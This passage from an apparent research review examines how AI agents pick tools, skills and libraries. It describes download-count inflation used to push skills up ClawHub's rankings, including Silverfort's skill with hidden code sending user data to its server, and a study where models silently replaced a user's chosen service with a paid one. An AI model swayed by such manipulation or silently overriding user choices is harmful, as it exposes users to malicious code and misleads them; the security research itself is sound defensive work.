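Blankenstein and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. In their tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5, changing tool parameters affected the models' choices least, and changing tool descriptions affected them much more. Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the edits the two studies made.

Blankenstein and colleagues replaced each parameter's description with random characters but kept the parameters' names and grouping. A model that sees a field called `city` hardly needs a description of it. Li and colleagues changed the names and grouping.

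The edits to the descriptions also differed in strength. Li and colleagues compared a brief, accurate description with a fuller one, so the model always had information about what the tool did. Replacing the description with random text removes that information, so it naturally has a larger effect.

Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the parameter text of all five APIs at once, which gave none of them an obvious advantage, whereas Li and colleagues always gave some tools the common version and the others the less common one. The measures also differ, because total variation distance reflects any change in the shares, while β reflects only a consistent shift towards one version. An edit that helps one API and hurts another could therefore produce a large distance and a β near zero.

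Li and colleagues' main listings had a one-sentence description and no explanation of the fields, so the model could only infer what input the tool needed from the field name. When they added explanations to the email fields, the name hardly mattered, which helps to reconcile the results. Real listings often give the same information in several places, so damage to one of them may have little effect. This also fits the success of the server descriptions that Wang and colleagues rewrote, which explained parameters as well as purpose.

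Other evidence is mixed. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025), a test of tasks that need several tools, describes cases in which models choosing between similar tools relied mainly on descriptions and overlooked parameters. When Li and colleagues let two email tools differ in all four parts at once, parameters had the largest estimated effect on four models, although Claude's estimates were imprecise. The description had the largest estimated effect on Qwen3.7-Plus. It seems safer to conclude that models look for a tool's input and purpose wherever the listing makes them clear than to rank one part above the others.

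### Visible and hidden flaws

In the tests described so far, the flaw was always visible in the listing. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, also planted flaws that are harder to see. They built 12 working tools and made six flawed variants of each, one for each type of flaw. Eight models then worked through 120 tasks with some of these variants among the real tools.

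The table shows how often a model called each type of flawed tool at least once when that type was present. The first column of figures averages the results for six larger models, which the researchers accessed through the models' providers: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Flaw | In the listing? | Six larger models | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
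|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated power, such as "research-grade" | Nothing to check it against | 21.6% | 19.7% | 28.4% |
| Needs a login | Left out | 9.4% | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| Works only for a special case, such as one city | Yes | 2.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Returns old, stored data | Yes | 2.1% | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| Outdated version | Yes | 0.9% | 25.5% | 16.7% |
| Requires a key the agent doesn't have | Yes | 0.8% | 24.5% | 29.2% |

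The larger models avoided nearly all the tools whose listings revealed the problem. They made mistakes much more often when a listing exaggerated its claims or left out a login requirement, which careful reading would have done less to prevent. The two small models made mistakes with almost every type of problem, so they often missed information that was in the listings.

The top row needs some caution, because choosing a tool with an exaggerated description isn't clearly an error given the information the model had. Asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called `advanced_convert_units` instead of the ordinary converter. The request didn't call for an advanced tool, but the listing gave no sign that it would fail. GPT-4.1 chose tools like this in 57.9% of the relevant tasks, and in 49.2% after Anand and Chattaraj toned down the wording. These choices account for a good part of the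 21.6% average. Only about 1% of Claude Opus 4.8's tool calls went to flawed tools of any type.

A small model may notice the right tool and still pick the wrong one. *Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) examined 198 wrong choices by three small open models and measured attention, the weight a model's internal calculations give to each part of its input. In 80% of the wrong choices, the correct tool's listing received the most attention, compared with 21% expected by chance. Moving the correct tool to the top of the list fixed only 18% of the errors, while artificially increasing the attention to its listing fixed 91%. The second method requires knowing the right answer, so it can help diagnose the errors but can't prevent them in practice. High attention also doesn't prove that a model understood the text, but these errors seem to arise mostly when the model weighs the options, after it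 has found the right one.

Models are good at noticing a plain mismatch between a listing and a request, such as the wrong region, a missing field for a copy or a key they don't have. They are worse at giving a numerical limit its proper weight when it appears alongside praise, and at discounting claims they can't check. Nearly all the evidence on numbers comes from one small model, GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5.4-mini went wrong only in the web search, and Wang's preregistered tests included no larger model. The results on parameters are more general because they cover five models from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8's results suggest that some of these weaknesses are smaller in stronger models, but a model's tier doesn't reliably predict them. GPT-5.2, which Anand and Chattaraj class as a frontier model, called flawed tools about five times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they class as mid-tier.

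Even an agent that reads listings well can't judge what they omit. This matters especially for skills, because agents usually read the full instructions only after choosing. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with pairs of skills that do the same job in *One Skill Too Many*. In one case, a project's `checkpoint` skill told the agent to save a handoff note without committing changes to the project's version history. When a similar skill called `checkpoint-2` was also installed, the agent used that one and committed the work.

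Across 312 pairs, adding a similar skill reduced use of the original by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for an unrelated skill. Reversing the order of the list changed use of the original by 0.6 points. The similar skills left out 73% of the relevant requirements that made the original worth installing. The agents still completed as many tasks as before, so a test of task completion alone would have missed the problem. When an agent used the similar skill instead of the original, its final reply named the similar skill in only 0.9% of cases.

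## Download counts, stars and scores as grounds for a choice

When a listing doesn't show whether a tool works, an agent can go by how many people already use it. This makes a high count worth faking. Twice in early 2026, security researchers used fake downloads to push a skill of their own up ClawHub's rankings.

### Fake downloads on ClawHub

Silverfort's researchers published a skill called Outlook Graph Integration, which let an agent schedule meetings and manage email. In a function named `send_telemetry`, they hid code that sent the username and the computer's full network name to a Silverfort server whenever an agent ran the skill. A real attacker could have taken files or access keys instead.

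A skill with no downloads would have attracted few users, so the researchers looked for a way to raise the count. ClawHub's normal download route blocked anyone who sent too many requests and ignored repeat downloads of a skill by the same user or internet address within an hour. But anyone could call the function that added to the counter directly, because the code declared it public instead of internal. A direct call skipped both checks and needed no login, only the skill's ID, which was visible in the website's traffic. The researchers requested more than 20,000 downloads this way, and within minutes the skill was at the top of the search results in its category.

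Over the next six days, the skill ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies. The number of users was probably smaller, since one person's agent could run the skill many times. It's unclear how many users picked the skill themselves and how many let an agent choose.

The researchers then asked their own OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. It chose the planted one and explained that it had the highest score. The fake downloads probably helped a lot, since 20,000 downloads add about 0.79 points to the score in Saha and colleagues' model (with the natural logarithm). But Silverfort describes only one choice and didn't repeat the test with the download count at zero. A skill with that name might have scored well for the request anyway. The highest-scoring skill would normally also come first in the results, so the agent may have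 picked it for its position and mentioned the score afterwards.

Silverfort sells security software, and its article promotes a plugin that checks skills before installation. But its account of the flaw is specific, and OpenClaw's team fixed it within 24 hours of the report on 16 March 2026.

About seven weeks earlier, while OpenClaw was changing its name from Clawdbot to Moltbot, the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly had faked downloads on the same registry. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, he published a skill called "What Would Elon Do", advertised as a way to make decisions like Elon Musk. Anyone who used it saw a message that they had just been hacked, harmlessly.

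O'Reilly told The Stack that the download counter had no rate limit and didn't check for repeat downloads, so he sent the same request in a loop until the count passed 4,000. This took the skill to the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries installed it before he ended the experiment. He also said the site's interface encouraged users to sort by popularity.

By March, the normal route had a rate limit and a check for repeats. The registry had apparently fixed the flaw O'Reilly used but left another way to reach the same counter.

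Skills published by real attackers have also had high download counts. On 2 February 2026, a researcher at Snyk found a malicious skill named `clawhub` with 7,743 downloads. It contained a disguised command that fetched a program from an unknown server. The registry removed the skill the next day. Even in June, half of all ClawHub skills had no more than 515 downloads, so this one would have looked unusually popular, whether its downloads were real or fake.

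### Inflated installs on skills.sh

Vercel had a similar problem with skills.sh, whose leaderboard ranks skills by number of installs. According to Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard*, people were trying to inflate their counts within days of launch.

Vercel now has an AI agent search the install records for signs of cheating. One sign is a steady flow of installs around the clock, because people install less at night and more after a popular post. The agent also looks for skills with unusually many installs per user, supposedly unrelated repositories whose installs surge at the same moment, and new skills that reach the top ten although nobody seems to have mentioned them online. Cheats who change internet addresses can still be detected, because automated installs can leave the same technical fingerprint each time.

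For each suspicious source, the agent recommends a response, from scaling down the count to removing the source from the leaderboard. A person confirms or rejects the finding, and confirmed cases become automatic rules.

This should make crude cheating harder, but Vercel gives no figures for how much fraud it catches or how often it suspects an honest publisher. A careful cheat could imitate human timing. The timing check may also become less useful as agents install more of the skills, since they can do so at any hour.

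### What Vercel tells agents to check

Vercel also publishes *find-skills*, the instructions that many agents follow when they look for a skill. An agent following them looks first at the leaderboard, because it shows the "most popular and battle-tested options". If nothing there fits, the agent runs a search and then applies three checks.

| Check | Instruction to the agent | What a cheat would need |
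|---|---|---|
| Installs | Prefer 1,000 or more and be cautious below 100 | Fake installs that get past Vercel's detection |
| Source | Trust official publishers such as Microsoft more than unknown ones | Control of a trusted publisher's account |
| GitHub stars | Be sceptical if the repository has fewer than 100 | Fake stars, which are for sale |

These checks are better than taking the top search result because they use information from outside the search, and anyone trying to cheat has to fake several things at once. Silverfort's skill had many downloads, but it would probably have failed the source check.

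The source is the hardest of the three to fake, because nobody else can publish under Microsoft's account without breaking into it. O'Reilly pointed out that an attacker who does break in gains all the trust the publisher has built up. The source check also favours large companies, including Vercel itself, over good independent developers.

The other two checks rely on counts that people can inflate. O'Reilly's 4,000 fake downloads were four times the preferred minimum, although he made them on a registry with weaker defences than skills.sh has now. None of the three checks involves reading the skill. O'Reilly advised reading what a skill does, looking at its files, and finding out who maintains it and when they last updated it.

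The instructions leave the final decision to the user, with the agent presenting the options and offering to install one. But for each option the user sees a short description, the install count, the source and a link, so the user's judgement may rest on much the same evidence as the agent's. If the user accepts, the install command skips any further confirmation.

### Popularity claims in the description

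A provider can also claim that its tool is popular. Faghih and colleagues included such claims in their paired tests of edited descriptions. The table shows how many times the edited tool was used for each use of the original.

| Claim in the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted by over 10,000 users | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| Trusted by over 100,000 users | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| Trusted by over 10,000,000 users | 1.27 | 0.98 |
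| Over 1,000 GitHub stars | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| Over 10,000 GitHub stars | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| Over 100,000 GitHub stars | 1.16 | 0.99 |

The claims gave a tool a small advantage with GPT-4.1 and none with Qwen2.5-7B. Larger numbers did no better, even when the claim rose from ten thousand users to ten million, which suggests that GPT-4.1 didn't treat the numbers as evidence of quality. Its inability to check them probably isn't the reason, because it responded much more strongly to the claim that a tool was maintained, which it couldn't check either.

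The reasoning model o4-mini responded more strongly, using a tool whose description claimed 100,000 users in 58.8% of trials and the version with the original description in 27.3%. But when the rival's description included the assertive sentence about being the most effective tool, o4-mini never used the one with the claim of 100,000 users. Across all ten models in the comparison with the original description, the models used the tool with the claim about users in 51.8% of trials and the unedited version in 43.6%.

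Vaguer phrases without numbers, such as "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers", added 16 to 18 points in Wang's main study. For GPT-5.4-nano, this works out to roughly 71% of choices against 29%, a much wider split than GPT-4.1 showed. Part of the difference is because Wang's models had to call exactly one tool, while GPT-4.1 could call both.

In Wang's earlier exploratory trials, popularity had the weakest effect of the four kinds of praise. It moved o4-mini's choices 21 points away from an even split, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's only 1 point.

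The provider made all of these claims in its own description, so a model has good reason to treat them as advertising. A count that the registry displays in a separate field would be better evidence, and models might give it more weight, but the experiments don't test that.

### Star ratings and reliability labels

In one condition of Wang's exploratory comparison of sales copy with neutral descriptions, the tool with sales copy had a three-star rating labelled "commercial partner". The table shows how often each model picked that tool in three consumer tasks.

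| Model | No rating | Three-star "commercial partner" rating |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 85% |
| o4-mini | 99% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 85% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 48% |

The rating lowered the tool's share with every model, by 13 to 42 points. Three stars may have suggested a mediocre tool, or the mention of a commercial partner may have counted against it. A plain "Sponsored" label had a similar or larger effect on four of the models, which suggests that the commercial connection mattered. With DeepSeek-V3, the label had little effect but the rating lowered the tool's share by 13 points, so the stars may have mattered too for that model.

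Wang didn't test a five-star rating or a rating without the commercial label, so the study provides no evidence that a good rating would help a tool. The exact effect sizes are also uncertain, because several effects in this part of the study were no longer clearly different from zero once Wang allowed for variation between tasks.

A reliability label should be more useful to a model than a star rating because it directly indicates how far to trust something. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested such labels on web search results. They had models answer factual questions with a search tool and replaced the right answer in the results with a plausible wrong one. For a question about the German chancellor, for example, the altered results named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The researchers then labeled the altered results and told the models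 to take the labels into account.

| Label on the altered results | Wrong answer adopted (average of six models) |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Reliability 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Reliability 0.50 | 71.8% |
| Reliability 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Reliability "Low" | 70.3% |
| Reliability "High" | 74.9% |

Labelling a result with a reliability of 0.10 reduced the models' use of wrong answers by only 3.9 points compared with no label, and by only 2.2 points compared with a label of 0.95. Word labels had a slightly larger effect than numbers. All six models adopted the wrong answer less often when the label was "Low" than when it was "High", but the average gap was only 4.6 points. Naming the source of a result also had little effect, as the models adopted the wrong answer 72.4% of the time when the source was Wikipedia and 71.1% when it was the social network X.

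GPT-OSS-20B accounted for much of the small drop. Its rate fell from 81.4% without a label to 68.6% with a reliability label of 0.10. It also fell to 72.5% with a label of 0.95, so the presence of a label, or the instruction to consider it, seems to have affected this model more than the number did.

The search test measured whether models believe information they have already received, which is a different task from choosing a tool. An agent comparing two skills can see both scores and take the higher one. In the search test, the agent had to decide whether a result was too unreliable to use, and it may not have had a better one. Labels might therefore work better in a registry, but the results are still a reason to doubt any plan that relies on agents giving proper weight to a quality score they are shown.

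They also make the Silverfort agent's explanation harder to interpret. A model can report that a tool has the highest score without understanding what the score measures, and ClawHub's search results don't explain the score.

### What downloads and stars measure

Even if nobody has inflated a download count, it may not measure quality. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a download shows that someone obtained a copy, not that they used it successfully. Much of the total can come from automated copies of the catalogue, test systems that reinstall everything for each run, and other packages that download the counted package automatically. A skill that fails on every computer can therefore still collect downloads.

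People star a GitHub project to bookmark it, show support or tell their followers about it, and they don't have to install it first. OpenClaw's stars, for example, reflected how interesting people found it. The project had about 83,000 stars when O'Reilly published his experiment, and it was less than three months old. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, wrote at the time that it wasn't finished and that most people without technical knowledge shouldn't install it.

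Stars have a further problem for skills. They belong to a whole repository, which can hold many skills, so an agent can't use them to compare skills in the same repository. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) selected popular skills from skills.sh by requiring at least 10 weekly downloads and a place in the top tenth by stars. The 5,410 skills selected all had at least 8,000 stars, but they came from only 241 repositories, an average of 22 skills each.

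Stars are also a poor guide to which skills developers actually reuse. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) traced how skills spread between GitHub repositories, using dated records of more than two million cases in which a repository acquired a skill. Almost all the copies came from a few repositories, and their star counts were almost unrelated to how often others copied from them. A repository's past copies predicted four times as many later copies as its stars did.

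Seddik then asked which repositories a security team should check first. He ranked them using data from before 1 April 2026 and counted the high-risk skills that other repositories acquired afterwards. These skills had executable files, advance permission to use tools or risky instructions, but weren't necessarily malicious. Checking the 100 repositories with the most stars would have prevented 0.5% of these acquisitions, compared with 14.9% for the 100 ranked highest by Seddik's statistical model, which used past copies, stars, age and the number of skills in a repository. So the most-starred repositories were mostly not the ones spreading high-risk skills, but this comparison doesn't show whether their skills were any better.

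An agent also needs to know whether a skill will suit the environment it runs in and whether all its files are there. *SkillsVote* (2026) points out that a skill's name, description and popularity don't show either.

### Buying stars

Stars are easy to fake because people can buy them. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for finding fake stars. One repository it detected had 111 stars, of which at least 109 were probably fake. The repository looked like a blockchain application, but its code stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. The suspected fakes would have lifted it past the minimum of 100 stars in Vercel's instructions.

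*How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (2025) examined how much effort it takes to fake the common popularity figures for open-source software, and concluded that assessments based on them are highly susceptible to fraud. A more elaborate score, which uses machine learning to judge whether someone still maintains a project, is also vulnerable because it uses the same kinds of figures as input.

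### Do fake counts bring real users?

Faking a count is useful only if other people respond to it. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) tested whether people do in two field experiments with Python packages and found no detectable effect in either.

For the first experiment, the researchers took 622 packages that had appeared on PyPI in the last week of April 2023 and had a public GitHub repository. They chose 100 at random and asked people they knew to star them. For 25 of the 100, they also bought 50 stars each from an online shop. The bought stars all came from accounts created around the same day, which suggests one way to detect them. By 21 May, the typical package among the 75 without bought stars had gained 19 more stars than the untreated packages, and the typical package among the 25 with bought stars had gained 69 more.

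Shen and Sood then compared downloads, leaving out those by known bots. After one month, and at four checks over the next four months, neither group's downloads differed significantly from those of the packages without added stars. The extra stars didn't lead to more copies of the code, proposed changes or reported problems either.

In the second experiment, a script downloaded each of 4,814 packages 100 times, while another 19,102 were left alone. The treated packages kept their artificial lead, but their real downloads didn't grow any faster afterwards.

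These results seem to conflict with Silverfort's, whose fake downloads were followed by 3,900 real runs. One possible reason is that Silverfort added 20,000 downloads instead of 100. Another is that its fake downloads also moved the skill to the top of the search results, while Shen and Sood kept their changes small enough that they were unlikely to affect rankings much. People may therefore have installed Silverfort's skill because they saw it first, even if the count itself didn't influence them. Silverfort also had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many people would have used the skill without the fake downloads.

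The field experiments also couldn't detect small effects. The download experiment couldn't rule out an increase of up to about 73% of the average number of downloads. An attacker might need a much smaller increase, since one company installing a malicious package can be enough.

It's also uncertain how far the results apply to agents. Shen and Sood suggest that developers may ignore a star count because a bad package can break their own software, so they have a reason to check the documentation and code. They expect much less scrutiny when an agent selects and installs packages with little supervision. They propose testing this by giving coding agents the same choice of packages with different star and download counts. The test would also measure the effect of a displayed count, which the experiments with sentences in a description do not settle.

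### When popularity is good evidence

Popularity still has some value, and human developers rely on it heavily. *Cross-Ecosystem Packages As Multilingual* (2026) cites a survey in which three out of four developers said they considered a project's stars before using or contributing to it. It also cites research showing that projects with more stars tend to have more forks, which are copies of the code that other developers make to change or extend it.

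Even a few stars can set a project apart from most others on GitHub. According to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), only about 10 million of the site's roughly 125 million repositories have ever received one. Projects with more stars also tend to be better documented. *Recipe for Discovery* (2025) examined about 35,000 repositories connected with the University of California and found that more than 90% of those with over 100 stars had a description and an introductory file. Almost 80% of those with 50 to 100 stars stated a licence, as did 87% of those with more than 200.

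Download counts, stars and scores are modest signs of quality, and popularity may partly result from good documentation. But an agent choosing from a registry often has nothing better. More than a third of the MCP servers in Afsar's sample failed to start, and nothing in their listings indicated this. A server with thousands of real users is much less likely to have that problem, because people would have noticed.

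*ADK Arena* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some more direct evidence. The researchers had two AI models write agents with each of 51 Python frameworks, which are packages of ready-made code for building agents. Each model wrote one agent per framework for each of four benchmarks. The researchers then checked whether each agent ran properly and could start on its benchmark's tasks.

The 26 frameworks with the most monthly downloads produced a working agent in 131 of 208 attempts (63%), compared with 101 of 200 (51%) for the other 25. Downloads were therefore of some use in predicting which framework would work. Part of the advantage probably came from the models' training data, which contains more code written with popular frameworks, but an agent that has to use a framework still benefits from that.

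Downloads were much less useful for finding the best framework. Only AG2 and Haystack produced working agents for all four benchmarks with both models, and they ranked 12th and 15th by downloads. The five most downloaded frameworks received over 93% of all downloads, and LangChain alone had 233 million a month, more than the next four combined. The frameworks differed far less in quality. An agent that always chose the most downloaded framework would have done reasonably well here but missed the two most dependable ones.

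How much a high count is worth also depends on how easily bad tools can get one. Suppose that 1% of the skills in a registry are harmful and that 10% of the honest ones have at least 1,000 installs. If only 1% of the harmful skills reach that number, then a skill with 1,000 installs has about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a tenth of the average risk. But if attackers fake their counts and half of the harmful skills reach 1,000, the chance rises to 4.8%. The same count now makes a skill nearly five times as risky as the average one. (The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured these shares for a real registry.)

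A minimum number of installs also holds back good new skills, even when there is no fraud. In the collection studied in *From Anatomy to Smells*, 56% of the 133,149 skills from skills.sh had fewer than 10 downloads a week. At 10 downloads a week, even a good new skill would need about two years to reach the 1,000 installs that Vercel instructs agents to prefer, and agents that follow this instruction would do little to speed it up.

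## When coding agents choose from memory or from the open web

A coding agent that needs a database for a user's app often doesn't consult a registry. Its candidates then come from the model's memory of its training, the web pages it opens, or both, and it has no registry score to rely on. It may also write the feature itself and install nothing.

Two companies that sell services to the makers of developer tools have published much of the evidence on these choices. The rest comes from academic studies of the code that models write.

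### How often coding agents search the web

In September 2026, Armature's *Which tools do Claude Code, Codex and Cursor choose?* compared Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Anysphere's Cursor on tasks that needed an outside service, such as emailing each invoice to a customer. Armature had coding agents write 75 realistic projects in 10 programming languages, then removed existing services from them so that the code wouldn't suggest which service to choose. The 1,163 prompts imitated four kinds of user, from people with no software background to engineers at large companies.

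Another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, played the user. The agent first studied the project and recommended a solution. The simulated user then accepted the top suggestion or told the agent to pick the best one and build it. Armature added this step because agents that couldn't ask for permission tended to write everything themselves. Adding the simulated user also changed which products the agent chose. For file storage, it began to choose Cloudflare R2 in sessions where it had previously always used Amazon S3. The results therefore depend partly on how the simulated user behaves, and a real user might reject the first suggestion.

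A second copy of Gemini judged the sessions. It rejected those in which the project already pointed to a provider or the agent never settled on one, and identified the chosen provider from the conversation and the code. Armature ran 16,893 sessions and kept less than a third (5,292) for publication, so this selection could greatly affect the results.

Codex searched the web in 94% of sessions, Cursor relied on the web in about two thirds, and Claude Code searched in only about 30%. In newer fields such as sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running code, Claude Code searched about 80% of the time. When Claude Code searched, it opened three times as many pages as Codex.

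Despite its high rate, Codex may not have found most of its candidates online. Nine out of ten of its queries used operators such as `site:`, which limits a search to one website. Armature gives the example of a search on auth0.com for password resets and social logins. Because that query names Auth0's site, it checks a candidate the model already had instead of finding a new one. Other queries limited the results to a few trusted sites, which also leaves out most of the web.

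Armature compared Claude Code, Codex and Cursor in groups of matching sessions, and all three chose the same tool in only 42% of the groups. For voice agents, Claude Code picked Twilio, Codex picked OpenAI's Realtime API and Cursor picked Vapi. Different search habits may explain some of these differences, but the agents also run on different models with different instructions, so the comparison can't show how much.

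A coding agent may be familiar with a product and still not choose it. Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026), a software company's summary of the same data, reports that PayPal came up in 139 sessions but agents never chose it, while they chose Stripe nine out of ten times when picking a payment product. The agents mentioned LangChain 194 times and picked it four times.

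Armature sells "growth services" to the makers of developer tools and describes the study as part of its work on influencing agents' choices. That business benefits from a finding that agents disagree and that vendors can sway them. But Armature published the prompts, reasoning and code changes for the sessions it kept, so others can check its judgements.

### What Claude Code picks by default

The research firm Amplifying ran a similar test earlier in the year with one agent, Claude Code. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave it open-ended requests such as "i need a database, what should i use" in four small new projects. The requests covered 20 categories and never named a product. The 2,430 prompts included only 270 distinct combinations of prompt and project, each run three times on each of three models.

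Claude Code gave an identifiable main choice in 2,073 responses. GitHub Actions, a service that tests and publishes code automatically, made up 94% of the choices in its category, and Stripe made up 91% of those for payments. Ong and Vikati also compared the three models within one programming ecosystem and found that they had the same favourite in 18 of the 20 categories. Because all three were Claude models, their agreement is weak evidence that the favourites are good.

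Claude Code's most common answer overall was to write its own solution, which it did in 252 cases (12%). It did so in 69% of the cases involving feature flags, the switches that turn parts of an app on or off for different users. Ong and Vikati checked 50 answers classed as custom code and found that about 80% had been classed correctly.

In July, *What Fable Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) repeated the test with Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful generally available Claude model.

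| Model | Training data up to | Custom code, share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | August 2025 | 11.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 13.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 20.5% |
| Fable 5 | January 2026 | 21.4% |

Ong and Vikati conclude that more capable models build more themselves. That may be right, but the test can't separate the effect of capability from that of newer training data. The largest increase came with newer training data, and Fable 5 barely differed from Opus 4.8.

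Some of Fable's reasons for building were practical. In one project it wrote its own login system because the hosted service Supabase "needs an account and API keys only you can create". It also wrote a simple cache, a temporary store for data the app uses often, because the project ran as a single process and could switch to the database Redis later. For about a third of its custom solutions, it named a product that could replace them. In these cases, the model was at least considering whether the product suited the project, not merely repeating the most familiar name.

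The February report lists several limits. Its test can't show whether a product chosen 90% of the time is the best one or just appears most often in the training data. Claude extracted the choices from its own answers, and the projects used only JavaScript, TypeScript and Python. Like Armature, Amplifying has an interest in the subject, since it sells companies measurements of how often agents choose their products, along with "playbooks" for getting chosen more often.

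### Does an agent favour its developer's products?

Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave Codex and Claude Code the same prompts in five projects. The agents had the same favourite in 7 of 12 categories, but in six of those it was custom code. Each agent's developer had bought one of the products compared. OpenAI owns Statsig, a service for feature flags and experiments, and Anthropic owns Bun, a program that runs JavaScript.

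| Product and owner | Codex (OpenAI) picks it | Claude Code (Anthropic) picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Statsig (OpenAI) | 27% | 0% |
| Bun (Anthropic) | 13% | 63% |

Lack of awareness doesn't explain the gaps, because Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 28% of its answers about feature flags, and Codex mentioned Bun in 73% of its answers about running JavaScript. But the Bun figures come from only 30 answers per agent, and these repeat ten combinations of prompt and project. Ong warns that the pattern doesn't prove deliberate steering, because differences in documentation or training data could also produce it. Comparing the results with those from the same models before the acquisitions would help to tell these explanations apart.

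Later work by Amplifying found that OpenAI's agent Dots defaults to OpenAI's own platform when it builds apps. This default may reflect the product's design more than the model's judgement. Amplifying also found that agents choose different tools when asked the same questions in Chinese instead of English.

Academic researchers had already found strong preferences for certain providers in models without web search or agent software. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, had seven models write code for 30 kinds of task that need an outside service, such as speech recognition. They measured how unevenly each model used the available providers with the Gini index:

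index = [(2·1 − n − 1)x₁ + (2·2 − n − 1)x₂ + … + (2·n − n − 1)x_n] / [n(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_n)]

Here n is the number of providers that appeared in the answers, and x₁ to x_n are how often the model used each one, from least to most. An even split gives 0. With ten providers, the index is 0.80 if one gets 90% of the uses and the other nine share the rest equally. The median across models and tasks was also 0.80. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service in 98.6% of its answers on speech recognition.

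Market share doesn't fully explain these preferences. For cloud hosting, the models used Amazon in more than 30% of their answers and Microsoft's Azure in 2%, while Zhang and colleagues cite market shares of 32% for Amazon and 23% for Azure. Which company owns the model doesn't fully explain them either. Across 15 tasks that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all served, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash preferred Google to Amazon, but so did Meta's Llama 3.1. Most of the other models preferred Amazon.

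The models sometimes replaced a service that the user had already chosen. One of the researchers had asked Gemini to fix code that used the speech tool Dragonfly, which is free, and Gemini rewrote the program to use a paid Google service. The models made this kind of swap in 2.0% of 571,057 answers to tasks that came with existing code. The rate is low, but users may not notice a swap when it happens, since 87% of the participants in a small study didn't. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rate may be different now.

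### Which libraries models use

Coding agents most often choose from memory when they pick libraries, the packages of ready-made code that programs import. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 525 Python tasks that didn't name a library. The models used the data library pandas in 58% of tasks and never used Polars, a newer alternative that was gaining GitHub stars twice as fast. When asked to start a web server project, they used Flask in 88% of answers and the newer FastAPI in 9%.

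The models also used the mathematics library NumPy for 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. This could be partly because the main prompt told them to use an external library, but Twist and colleagues found similar preferences with other wordings.

They also regard each model's use of only 32 to 39 different libraries as a sign of low diversity. This evidence is weaker because the reference solutions for the same tasks used only 34, so the tasks may not have called for more.

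A model can recommend one option and use another. Twist and colleagues asked each model to rank programming languages for five projects and, separately, to write the code. The model's top recommendation matched its most-used language in only 7 of 40 cases. Asking an agent for the best option is therefore a poor way to predict what it will install.

For *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) had six models answer 112 Python questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The external libraries the models imported had a median of 6,962 GitHub stars and were about eight years old. Choosing old, popular libraries is cautious and often sensible, since their bugs have had time to be found and fixed, but it leaves little room for newer libraries that are better.

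Agents working in existing projects have less to decide. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2026) examined 26,760 code changes that agents had proposed on GitHub. The agents imported libraries in 29.5% of them but added a new dependency, a library the project didn't already use, in only 1.3%. They imported 3,988 different external libraries, far more than the models in the earlier tests. Twist and Zhang suggest that the context of a project encourages agents to use a wider range of libraries. A simpler explanation is that the projects' human developers had already chosen most of them.

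The 1.3% may be too low. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) found about 24,000 dependencies that agents had added, while Twist and Zhang found 2,128 in the same collection of code changes. Singla and colleagues included more programming languages, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

The researchers also found that 2.46% of the versions that agents added or updated to had security flaws known at the time, compared with 1.64% of those that people chose. A safe version was already available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. Moving to a safe version required a major upgrade in 36.8% of the agents' cases and 12.9% of the human ones, which suggests that the agents' versions were often further out of date. Models that recall version numbers from training would make this kind of mistake. But the researchers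 didn't test the cause, and the agents and people may have been working on different tasks.

Ordinary coding tests miss such problems, because a program can pass all its tests with a vulnerable library. Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark that would also score the choice of dependencies. In some tasks, the project would already include a suitable library, which the agent should reuse. Other tasks would call for a new library, encourage the agent to add one it doesn't need, or require it to choose a safe version. Each task would come with and without explicit rules, to separate following instructions from good judgement.

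### Skills and packages that don't exist

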